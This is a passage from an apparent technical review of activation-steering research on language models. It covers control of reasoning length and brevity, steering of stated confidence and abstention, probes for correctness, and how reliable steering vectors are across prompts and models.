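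Across four models and six mathematics benchmarks, DyCon reduced token use by 4% to 41%, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points. On GPQA Diamond, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used 29% fewer tokens with DyCon and gained 8.6 points. When Sheng and colleagues steered the same model to write 11% fewer tokens on GPQA, it lost almost 6 points. The two experiments had different baselines, so the exact figures are not comparable, but they show that a model can use fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

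Tu and colleagues also compared DyCon with three methods that steer activations. The table gives results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with the share of tokens saved followed by the change in accuracy in percentage points. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 26%, −0.4 | 27%, −1.8 | 15%, −6.7 |
| Controlling Thinking Speed | 29%, −2.0 | 61%, −4.2 | 3%, 0 |
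| Manifold Steering | 43%, −3.6 | 64%, −3.0 | 35%, +3.3 |
| DyCon | 19%, 0 | 28%, +0.5 | 16%, +3.3 |
| DyCon with a constant in place of d | 31%, −3.6 | 34%, −1.5 | 41%, −16.7 |

DyCon kept accuracy best on MATH-500 and GSM8K, but it saved fewer tokens than most of the other methods. A fairer ranking would adjust every method to save the same number of tokens and then compare accuracy. The AIME figures are rough because each problem is worth 3.3 points.

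The last row is the most informative, because it differs from the full method only in the estimate of remaining length. When a constant replaced that estimate, the model reflected less on hard problems too and solved five fewer of the 30 AIME problems. A steering vector with a fixed strength has the same limitation, since it applies the same push whether the model has already found the answer or is still far from it. The estimate is therefore useful even if the model itself does not use the information behind it.

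### Hidden units that track the length so far

Some of the evidence on the length of ordinary output comes from *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, in which researchers had models summarize sentences. They looked for hidden units that predict how many tokens the model has already written, which is closer to a counter than to a plan for the final length. In Llama-2-7B, the outputs of the second attention layer predicted this count almost perfectly, with R² scores of 0.95 to 0.99.

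The first of three prompts asks for the sentence without its less important tokens and doesn't specify a length. The second also states how many tokens to delete. The third, called Priming, states the length of the original sentence, how many tokens to keep and how many to delete.

Under Priming, multiplying the single unit most related to length by a positive factor made summaries shorter, and a negative factor made them longer. Under the other two prompts, positive factors did not shorten the summaries. Rescaling the units least related to length hardly changed the output under any prompt, so the effect depends on the choice of units.

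A counter would explain the difference between prompts. When the prompt says to keep 12 tokens, the model can compare the count so far with 12. If the edit inflates the count, it reaches 12 too early and the model stops. Without a target, the model has nothing to compare the count with, so inflating it need not end the summary. The prompt that gives only the number of deletions is an intermediate case, because the model would first have to work out how many tokens remain. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

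A running count also fits their finding that the edit must continue throughout the summary. They rescaled the units at every output token, and could not control the length when they did so only at the first. A plan stored before the response should have been easier to change at the start than a running count, which the model can recompute at each token.

The summaries also kept most of their content. Under Priming, their overlap with the reference summaries increased, which the researchers attribute partly to a closer match in length.

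### Vectors for brevity

A steering vector can also come from an instruction to be brief. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one ended with a request such as "The answer should be brief". They took the difference between the mean activations at the last token with and without the request, scaled it to norm 1, and added it at every token position in one layer.

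The effect on Microsoft's Phi-3 model is gradual. Asked for a movie plot involving dreams, fist fighting and a superpower, it gave responses of these lengths:

| Steering strength | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 324 | 228 | 203 | 81 | 23 |
| Sentences | 15 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

Across 50 prompts, stronger steering shifted the whole distribution of response lengths downwards. A steering vector from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B also shortened the base version's responses.

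Stolfo and colleagues then tested Phi-3 on 200 prompts with the instruction to use at most n sentences, where n ranged from 1 to 5, and steered with the brevity vector at a strength of 20. Steering made the model keep to the limit significantly more often for all five values of n. But the vector and its strength were the same for every limit, so they carried no information about how many sentences were allowed, and making any response shorter makes it more likely to stay within a maximum. With a limit of five sentences, the steered responses still varied in length and did not collapse to a single sentence, so the model seems to have combined the general push toward brevity with the number in the prompt. The researchers also report positive results for longer responses and for exact lengths.

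More recent experiments confirm that brevity is fairly easy to steer. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, built similar vectors from 540 pairs of prompts for two Llama and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They tried four layers and five strengths in each model. Steering generally worked best at the second-earliest of the four, slightly before the middle of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it worked well at layer 14 of 32. Asked how to be more productive when working from home, the steered model replied, "Set boundaries: Work in a quiet space, avoid distractions."

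Kang and colleagues measure success as the share of tokens that steering removes, 1 − (steered length / normal length), with a minimum of 0. This measure has no target length, so a response cut from 300 tokens to 60 scores 0.8, and one cut to 15 scores 0.95, whether or not the user wanted something that short. They partly correct for this by combining the score with a second model's rating of the response's relevance and coherence, so a short but useless answer gets a low combined score.

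### Hitting a target length

These vectors make a response shorter or longer, but none of them specifies a number of tokens. To get a desired length, a user would have to measure how length changes with steering strength for every model and type of task, and even then would control only the average length. Sheng and colleagues found that the same strength has very different effects across tasks and models. At a strength of −0.1, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote 73% fewer reasoning tokens on GPQA, 58% fewer when predicting the result of running code and only 2% fewer when writing code. On GPQA, the same strength removed 25% of the tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model and 9% in QwQ-32B.

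The prompt contained the target length in the cases where steering brought responses closer to it. The Priming prompt specifies how many tokens to keep, and rescaling a unit corrects the model's tendency to write too much or too little. Phi-3's instruction likewise gives the maximum number of sentences, and the vector makes the model less likely to exceed it.

A model can also learn to follow such numbers more precisely. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers and for keeping to a length stated in the prompt. The trained model keeps to these lengths across a wide range of tasks, and users can smoothly trade accuracy against computation by changing the number. Unlike activation steering, this method requires changing the model's weights.

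Steering with a fixed strength also lacks feedback, because the strength doesn't change when the response is running long or short. The regression in DyCon could supply this feedback, since it estimates the remaining length at every paragraph break. A controller could then increase the steering strength when the estimate exceeds the tokens left in the budget and reduce it when the estimate falls below that number. Tu and colleagues use the estimate to save tokens where the model seems close to finishing, not to reach a chosen length.

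## Can a model's confidence be turned up or down?

Length is a single quantity, but "confidence" can refer to several. Suppose a model has to name the largest lake in Sweden, which is Vänern, and the options are Vättern, Vänern, Mälaren and Hjälmaren. It gives "Vättern" a probability of 48% and "Vänern" 40%, so it answers Vättern. When the user asks how sure it is, it writes "90%". When the question includes "I don't know" as a fifth option, the model picks that instead.

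The model's *answer probability* is 48%, its *stated confidence* is 90%, its choice is to *abstain*, and its answer is wrong. Steering could change any one of these and leave the others alone. Raising the stated number to 99% would not correct the answer, and stopping the model from abstaining would turn an honest "I don't know" into an error. (The "answer confidence" probe of Dong and colleagues predicts whether the answer is correct, not how sure the model sounds.)

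Confidence is well *calibrated* if it matches accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. If a model's confidence is always 60% and 60% of its answers are right, this error is zero, but the confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC measures how well confidence separates the two.

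### Steering the choice to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options, then asked them again with a fifth option for abstaining. The second time, they also told the models, falsely, that some questions might have no correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 64% to 69%. It abstained more often when its original answer had a low probability.

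The model's raw probabilities tend to be too extreme, so the researchers divided the options' scores by a constant (4.1 for GPT-4o) before computing these probabilities. If one of two options scores 4 points higher than the other, dividing by 4.1 lowers its probability from 98% to 73% without changing the order of the options.

Steering requires access to activations, so for this part they used Google's Gemma 3 27B. On a separate set of questions, they computed the margin between the most likely real option and the abstain option:

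m = max(C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄) − C(abstain)

where C is the corrected probability. Among the questions that Gemma answered correctly, they took 25 with a high margin and 25 with a low one, balanced so that no option number dominated. The average probability of the chosen answer was 0.64 in the high group and 0.29 in the low group. The steering vector is the difference in means between the two groups at the last token of the prompt. All 50 answers were right, so the vector cannot simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

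The researchers scaled the vector to 3% of the activation's length and multiplied it by at most 2, so the edit was small. They added it to one layer at a time and tested the model on 500 new questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them. The table shows the two extremes, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The shares of right and wrong answers are calculated from the reported accuracy on answered questions, which was 59.2% at one extreme and 53.7% at the other.

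| Share of all questions | Strongest low-confidence steering | Strongest high-confidence steering |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Answered correctly | 19.8% | 49.9% |
| Answered wrongly | 13.7% | 43.1% |

From one extreme to the other, the shares of right and wrong answers both rose by about 30 percentage points. Gemma answered many more questions, but its answers were somewhat less likely to be right. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

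The main comparison is with no steering rather than with a norm-matched control. But a random disturbance would not be expected to raise abstention when steering one way and lower it when steering the other, so the direction must matter. Its meaning is less clear. The margin includes the probability of abstaining, and the edit is made at the token that produces the answer, so the vector may only be raising or lowering the score of the fifth option.

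Kumaran and colleagues tried to settle this with a *mediation analysis*, which divides an effect among its possible routes. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving between the abstain option and the real ones, and 26% to a change in how readily Gemma abstains at a given level of confidence. They conclude that steering works mainly through confidence. But under greedy decoding, Gemma abstains when the abstain option has the highest probability, that is, when m is negative. A change in m would therefore explain most of the change in abstention, whatever caused m to change. Freezing the later layers would be more informative because it would isolate any direct effect of steering on the answer scores.

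A model can also abstain more often without being less confident, if it needs more confidence to answer. The researchers tested this by telling models to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. Models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o was much more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original wording, so the researchers had to choose a better one from 20 paraphrases.

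### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, steered models' stated confidence. They asked three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to solve a problem, without solving it. To build the steering vector, they repeated each question under 11 prompts designed to draw out different levels of confidence. For each question, they took the average activation of runs with ratings above 75 and subtracted the average for runs with ratings below 25. They then averaged these differences over all questions.

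This subtraction cancels out the question's topic and difficulty but not the wording of the prompts, which differs between the two sides. The vector may therefore partly represent an instruction to sound sure, much like the brevity vector that Stolfo and colleagues made from requests to be brief.

The table shows the average stated confidence, in percent. A strength of 1 would make the added vector as long as the average activation. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

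| Model and dataset | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 18 | 29 | 37 | 45 | 55 | 71 | 86 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 23 | 51 | 57 | 65 | 65 | 89 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 29 | 36 | 49 | 66 | 82 | 84 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 53 | 54 | 56 | 60 | 61 | 63 | 64 |

Miao and Ungar describe the relationship between steering strength and confidence as approximately linear. This fits Llama, but Mistral's confidence on MATH stays the same between strengths of 0 and +0.25, then jumps by 24 points. On TruthfulQA, Qwen's confidence shifts by only 12 points across the full range of strengths. Vectors computed on MATH also shifted confidence on three other datasets, though only weakly in Qwen. Vectors from the base models also changed the stated confidence of the instruction-tuned versions. In the instruction-tuned Llama, a strength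 of −0.5 lowered stated confidence from 88% to 39%.

These are large edits. Relative to the activation, the vector added at the highest strength is more than ten times as large as the largest one in the abstention experiment, and it acts on every generated token.

Steering could not affect accuracy here, because the models did not solve any problems. When one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, Miao and Ungar found that accuracy fell as they steered stated confidence more strongly, though they give no figures. A vector meant to change only how sure the model sounds can evidently interfere with its problem-solving.

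### Stated confidence and correctness inside the model

Miao and Ungar argue that a model that states 90% confidence but is right half the time has information about its own accuracy and doesn't use it. They had models solve each problem 50 times without mentioning confidence, then trained a linear probe for each model to predict the share of correct attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. They trained a second probe to predict the model's stated confidence. The two probes' weights were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer.

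That number alone is weak evidence, since random directions would be nearly orthogonal too. So Miao and Ungar extracted ten predictive directions for each quantity and measured the angles between the two sets. The average angle was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with 79 degrees for random sets. This supports their claim that the two quantities are largely separate.

The result is less tidy when the directions are computed from differences in means. With a prompt for a rating alone, the confidence and accuracy directions had a cosine similarity of up to +0.26. With a prompt for both a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for confidence. But their combined prompt puts the rating first, so the model gives it before writing any reasoning. The cause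 must be the prospect of solving the problem, or something else in the wording of the prompt.

Their method for improving calibration uses both directions. The accuracy probe first estimates how likely the model is to solve a problem. They then choose the steering strength that, on average, makes the model state that probability as its confidence. For example, if the probe estimates that Llama has a 37% chance of solving a MATH problem, the strength should be −0.25, going by the table above. If it estimates 86%, the strength should be +0.75.

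This table gives the expected calibration error on MATH, in percentage points. SteerConf is an earlier method that combines the ratings from several cautious and confident prompts.

| Model | No steering | SteerConf | Adaptive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as four- to sevenfold, but the figures work out at between 3.4 and 10.6 times. The gain is large in every model. However, the information behind it comes from the probe, which was trained on many graded solutions, and a developer could show users the probe's estimate without steering the model. Steering makes the model state that estimate in its own output. The model's mathematics doesn't improve, because the solutions come from a separate, unsteered run.

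### Steering towards correct answers

Researchers can also steer a model along the accuracy direction to see whether it makes fewer mistakes. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with six models in *The Confidence Manifold*, where "confidence" means the model's internal representation of correctness. They trained a linear probe on the last token's activation to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same TruthfulQA question. They then scaled the probe's weight vector to length 1 and added it to the activations at every token in one layer, with strengths from −5 to 5.

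On 617 questions not used to train the probe, Qwen2-7B gave a wrong answer 56% of the time without steering. The error rate rose to 61% at a steering strength of −5 and fell to 52% at +5, a swing of 9.1 points. Random vectors changed the error rate by 0.8 points and orthogonal vectors by 0.3, so the effect depends on the direction. The 9.1-point figure is for Qwen2-7B alone, although the paper's abstract attributes it to six models. Across all six, the swing ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

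More than half of the swing in Qwen2-7B's error rate comes from steering that makes the model worse. Compared with no steering, the best setting lowered the error rate by about 4 percentage points, or roughly 25 fewer wrong answers out of 617. This is much smaller than the changes in abstention and stated confidence, which is not surprising, because a model can state any confidence from 0 to 100 regardless of what it knows but can only answer correctly if it has the relevant fact.

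The direction may not represent correctness in general either. A probe trained on TruthfulQA alone did little better than chance on three other datasets, with average AUCs between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model. Correct and incorrect answers in TruthfulQA may differ partly in whether they repeat a popular misconception. Training on several datasets raised the AUC to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models, but Cho and colleagues did not test whether steering also works on other datasets.

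After the direction was removed from the activations, probes could no longer tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The paper concludes that the direction is necessary for detecting whether an answer is correct. This does not show that the model needs the direction to answer correctly.

### When the model forms its confidence

Steering a model's plan for its stated confidence requires that the plan be present in the activations before the model states it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model works out its confidence when a user asks for it, or automatically evaluates each answer and stores the result. They had Gemma 3 27B rate its confidence in its own short answers to trivia questions. The prompt contained the question, the answer and a newline before the rating instructions, so the activation at the newline cannot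 contain anything about the request.

Steering at the newline nevertheless raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to give the rating, worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the newline had no effect. Neither did steering at the last token before the answer, which suggests that the rating depends on an evaluation the model makes only once it has an answer.

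The researchers also swapped activations at the newline between questions. When they replaced the newline activation for an answer Gemma had rated highly with one from a low-confidence answer, the rating fell. It changed less when both answers had high confidence ratings, so the swap must have transferred something about confidence as well as the content of the other answer.

Kumaran and colleagues then blocked attention between tokens to find out which ones the rating depends on. Blocking the last prompt token from attending to the question and answer changed the first token of the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking its attention to the newline changed the rating in up to 21% of cases, but only with a shorter prompt. When more than a hundred tokens of instructions come in between, the information seems to reach the end of the prompt by other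 routes. The researchers call the stored evaluation the dominant source of the rating but not the only one, and a 21% effect doesn't support a stronger claim.

In this setup, the stated confidence is a planned attribute only from the end of the answer onwards, when a stored representation influences the rating the model will give. Steering the confidence leaves accuracy unchanged because the answer is already in the prompt. This timing also explains why the last token before the answer doesn't matter for the rating. That token does matter in the abstention experiment, which also used Gemma 3 27B, because abstaining is one of the answer options and the model chooses it at that token.

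In Miao and Ungar's experiments, the models instead rate their chances before they have an answer to evaluate, so they must judge the problem itself or follow a habit of stating high numbers. Ratings given before and after answering may look the same even if they come from different processes.

### Separating stated confidence from answer probability

Answer probability and stated confidence usually rise and fall together, so a steering vector for one may work only because it contains some of the other. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) separated the two in Gemma 4 31B. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence. A later prompt showed the model its answer and had it choose between giving that answer to a fictitious user and saying "I don't know".

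Across eight models, stated confidence predicted this later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUC 0.16 higher on average. Answer probability predicted both about equally well. The activations show a similar pattern. A probe on Gemma 4's activations at the token after the answer, before the second prompt, predicted the later decision with an AUC of 0.94. A probe for correctness at the same token reached only about 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUC for the decision was 0.68.

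Kumaran built one difference-in-means vector from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low probability. Their cosine similarity was between 0.35 and 0.48 in the layers he steered. To isolate what is specific to stated confidence, he subtracted from the first vector its projection onto the second. For example, if the stated-confidence vector were (1, 2) and the probability vector were (2, 0), their cosine similarity would be 0.45. The projection would be (1, 0), and subtracting it would leave (0, 2), which has no component along the probability vector.

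Subtracting this remainder from the activations, which steers towards low confidence, made Gemma 4 withhold more answers. Adding it had a smaller effect, probably because the model withheld only about 15% of its answers without steering. The reverse test, which used the part of the probability vector not shared with stated confidence, also affected whether the model withheld answers. Kumaran shows the sizes of these effects only in a graph. The answers were already fixed, so steering could change which ones the user saw but not how many were right.

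Whether Gemma 4 stands by an answer therefore seems to depend on at least two separable signals. The same test was not practical in Gemma 3 27B, where the two vectors have a similarity of about 0.80, so it is unclear which signal the earlier abstention experiment changed in that model.

Kumaran took the vectors from the token after the answer but added them at the last token of the second prompt, where the model makes its decision. The experiment shows that these directions can influence the decision, but not that the model retrieves what it stored after the answer. Adding the vectors at the token after the answer, as in the experiments on ratings, would test this directly.

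## How often does steering work, and can failure be predicted?

Many steering results are averages over a set of prompts. For example, Miao and Ungar raised Llama's average stated confidence on MATH from 45% to 86%, but its stated confidence could still have fallen on some problems.

Suppose a researcher steers a model on 100 prompts and measures how much the score of the desired answer rises relative to the alternative. If this relative score rises by 2 on 70 prompts and falls by 1 on the other 30, the mean shift is (70 × 2 − 30 × 1) / 100 = +1.1, even though steering lowered the score on 30% of the prompts. A vector that raised the relative score by 1.1 on every prompt would have the same mean shift but be far more dependable.

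A shift toward the desired answer does not always change the model's answer. If the desired answer starts 3 points behind, a shift of +2 still leaves it 1 point behind, and the model answers as before. The share of prompts where steering produces a shift in the right direction can therefore be much higher than the share where the answer changes.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) was the first paper to study how the effect of steering varies from one input to the next. Its experiments used 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them about a chatbot's opinions and character. One dataset tests for a preference for immediate rewards by asking, for example, whether the model would rather have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week.

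They built their vectors with Panickssery and colleagues' method and added them at the last token of the prompt in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they computed the score of the desired option minus the score of the other option at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to these differences. They call the slope *steerability*. A question with a negative slope is *anti-steerable*, because adding more of the vector makes the desired answer less likely.

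Slopes varied widely within every dataset. Every dataset had some anti-steerable questions, and in several, almost half were anti-steerable. The questions about immediate rewards formed two separate clusters, so their average describes neither cluster well. Tan and colleagues repeated their search for the best layer on the worst datasets and almost always found the same layer, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain the failures.

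Part of the variation comes simply from how the answer options are labeled. In one dataset, steering worked better when the desired option was labeled B, and in another when it was labeled A. Many datasets also showed a difference between "Yes" and "No". This bias appeared even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they built the vectors. It explains much of the variation in some datasets but leaves most of it unexplained in others.

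Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would improve steering. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at a strength of 1 on 36 datasets from the same collection. Their seven prompt types combined up to three elements: an answer letter already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five example questions with answers.

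Depending on the prompt type, 29% to 43% of test questions moved in the direction opposite to the intended one. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. A vector with no consistent effect would produce roughly 50%, so the vectors for the worst datasets were no better than chance. The average vector was clearly better than chance but far from reliable.

No prompt type was clearly best. Vectors from different prompt types often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, attributes the unreliability to how the model represents a behavior rather than to the wording of the training prompts.

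However, whether steering fails on a particular question depends on the vector as well as the question. Two vectors for the same behavior often had their largest effects on different questions. The effects of vectors built from example questions alone were negatively correlated with those of many other vectors.

### Directional agreement

Panickssery and colleagues' method averages the activation differences dᵢ between the matching and opposite answers to each question i. *Directional agreement* is the mean cosine similarity between these differences and the resulting vector v:

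agreement = (1/n) Σ (dᵢ·v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

A value of 1 means all the differences point in the same direction. The table shows two toy cases with two questions each, and all four differences have length √10.

| Activation differences | Steering vector | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0.95 |
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.32 |

In the second case, most of each difference cancels out in the average. Turning the activation for the opposite answer into the one for the matching answer would require adding (1, 3) for the first question and (1, −3) for the second, but the vector adds only (1, 0) to both. For a new question with a difference of (−1, 3), the vector would point away from the desired answer. Low agreement should therefore weaken the average effect and shift many prompts the wrong way.

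Across 36 datasets, Braun and colleagues found that higher agreement went with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. They also measured the cancellation directly and found that the individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector v in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all differences in a dataset had the same length, agreement would equal the length of v divided by that length, so these ratios correspond to an agreement of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even a good vector therefore captures only part of the difference between the two answers to a given question.

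A related measure is how well the two groups of activations separate along v. The groups hardly overlap in the most steerable datasets and overlap heavily in the least steerable ones. The thesis reports that trained linear classifiers could separate the groups even in a dataset that was hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the model represents the behavior along some direction other than v, because each classifier had only 1,000 training activations of 4,096 numbers each, and with so few examples a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups it is trained on.

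Raising directional agreement doesn't necessarily make steering work better. When the two prompts in each pair began with opposite instructions, agreement was higher and ten pairs gave nearly the same vectors as the full set, but these vectors steered no more reliably. This is probably because every pair contained the same two instructions, so the differences all included whatever the instructions contributed, whether or not it affected the answer. The vectors for brevity and stated confidence also come from prompts that differ in their instructions, so high agreement would be weak evidence that they work on every prompt.

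### Tests on other models and other predictors

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) repeated the analysis on six newer Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets on character, truthfulness and safety. Across all combinations of dataset and layer, directional agreement correlated with steerability at 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model.

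They also tested a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations. Its correlations with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. Across all models, the correlation was 0.76, which accounts for about 58% of the variation. They call this ratio the best predictor, but directional agreement had slightly higher rank correlations in all six models, so the two predict steerability about equally well. Both measures predict how well a vector works on a whole dataset, but not which prompts it will fail on.

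To find out why these measures work, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of a behavior. Both measures had rank correlations of about 0.9 with how well the steering vector matched that direction. This suggests that steering often fails because the vector is a poor estimate of the right direction. Braun instead favors the explanation that some behaviors have no single direction. The artificial data can't show which explanation is right, because every behavior in it has one direction by design.

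*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) predicts steering success using the logit lens, which converts the activation at an intermediate layer directly into token scores. The predictor is the share of prompts for which the correct next token scores highest. Across 24 sets of simple prompts that Billa built, each with two possible answers, such as the continent of a country, the highest share at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in five models. Among tasks that differed more in format and number of answers, the correlation was only 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance.

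The logit lens also helped in choosing which layer to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, steering towards "Paris" on prompts whose answer was "London" worked at layer 22 of 26 but had no effect at the middle layer. Information can be present many layers before a vector can steer it. For sequences such as the days of the week, a small neural network could recover the next item from layer 5 with 91% accuracy, while the logit lens recovered nothing before layer 18.

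Billa argues that steering works where the vector already points towards the answer token in the model's output. Freezing the later layers isolates this direct effect, but plans can act indirectly, so the predictor may not apply to them. For example, steering at the newline in Gemma-3-27B changed a rhyme several tokens later through attention, and the logit lens might detect nothing at the newline.

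### Transfer to other prompts and models

A vector is more useful if it still works when the prompt changes. Tan and colleagues computed vectors on ordinary prompts, then applied them to prompts with an added statement that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. For a dataset about whether the model thinks people are observing it, one added statement was "You believe you are being watched by humans."

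Vectors that worked well on the ordinary prompts mostly worked on the changed ones too. The rank correlation between steerability in the two settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But steering was weaker on average on the changed prompts, especially in Qwen. Transfer also tended to be worse when the added statement had changed the model's unsteered behavior more, although this correlation was weak in both models. This is inconvenient for users, who are most likely to need steering when the model does not already behave as they want.

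The same datasets were easy or hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, not the model. They found similar agreement with a smaller Gemma model and with Llama-3.1-70B.

This conclusion probably doesn't extend to plans. Ma and Rui used the same couplets for every model in their rhyming experiments, yet steering at the newline could redirect only Gemma-3-27B. Multiple-choice options are in the prompt for every model, but a model has a stored rhyme only if it computes one early and keeps it.

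### Predicting the outcome of a single attempt

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tried to predict whether steering would work for a given prompt and steering strength. They steered three models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or adopting the persona of a lawyer. They used 50 prompts, two kinds of steering vectors and up to 45 strengths, and generated 1.4 million responses.

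GPT-5-nano labeled each response as *under-steering* if it lacked the concept, *success* if it contained the concept and still answered the prompt, or *over-steering* if it no longer answered the prompt coherently. These labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on a sample of 600 responses.

As strength increases, under-steering becomes rarer and over-steering more common, so success peaks at an intermediate strength. The position and width of this peak vary greatly between concepts and less between prompts. The table shows how often difference-in-means vectors succeeded, averaged over all strengths.

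| Model | All concepts | Form and wording | Tone and structure | Persona, topic and framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19% | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 12% | 30% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16% | 9% | 21% | 20% |

These rates include many strengths that nobody would choose in practice, so a well-tuned vector would do better. They exclude prompts where the unsteered model already showed the concept.

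To predict the outcome, Fan and colleagues generated the first six tokens with the steered model and then ran the unsteered model on the same text, so any difference between the two sets of activations must come from the steering. They measured properties of this difference, such as how closely it still pointed along the steering vector at several layers and tokens. A classifier made of many small decision trees used these measurements to predict one of the three classes. For difference-in-means vectors, more than 75% of the information the classifier used came from the first two tokens.

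The classifier reached a macro-F1 of about 0.7 on 30 concepts it had not seen in training, and about 0.8 on new prompts for concepts it had seen when the vectors were differences in means. F1 combines the share of a class's cases that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the three classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

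The classifier's performance varies widely between classes, which this score doesn't show. It recognized 87% to 93% of over-steered responses, but labeled 20% to 37% of successes as under-steered. In a hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the classifier correctly labels 130 of them but also labels 80 failures as successes. Its F1 for success would be 0.63, and 38% of the attempts it labeled as successes would be failures. A classifier like this can filter out most incoherent responses early, but it can't guarantee that a particular response will show the desired attribute.

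Prediction is more useful for choosing a steering strength. Fan and colleagues ranked the strengths for each prompt by their predicted chance of success, then generated full responses at up to 20 of them, stopping once one worked. This achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength, with 11% of the generated tokens. A judge still had to check each full response.

### How far the findings apply to planned attributes

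Most of these experiments steer general behaviors or concepts, and none shows that the model had planned the attribute. In the multiple-choice experiments, the model answers right after the edited token, so it has no time to carry out a plan. Fan and colleagues built their vectors from finished texts that showed the concept.

Their list includes some concepts close to length and confidence. Responses of exactly two or four sentences are in the group for form and wording, which had the lowest success rates, while hedging and confident phrasing are in the group for tone and structure. Both groups also contain many unrelated concepts, so their rates are only a rough guide to how well length and confidence can be steered. An exact number of sentences is a much stricter target than a shorter response, so the low rates for form are consistent with the finding that brevity is easy to steer.

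Miao and Ungar tested transfer between datasets for stated confidence, and Cho and colleagues tested it for correctness, but neither result shows for how many prompts the attribute moved in the wrong direction.

Wrong-way effects probably occur with planned attributes too, since researchers steer them with the same kinds of vectors. The usual way of counting successes can hide these effects. Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. steered each example away from the model's original answer or decision and counted how many flipped. If the vector pushed an example the wrong way, the model would have kept its original answer, just as it would if the vector had no effect. Measuring the change in the answer's score for each example would distinguish the two cases.

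Directional agreement is harder to apply to planned answers, because it requires two activations for each question. Vectors for a planned answer usually come from one set of questions that lead to "yes" and another set that lead to "no", so there are no per-question differences to compare with the average. Researchers can still measure how well the two sets separate, for example by the signal-to-noise ratio or the AUC of a probe.

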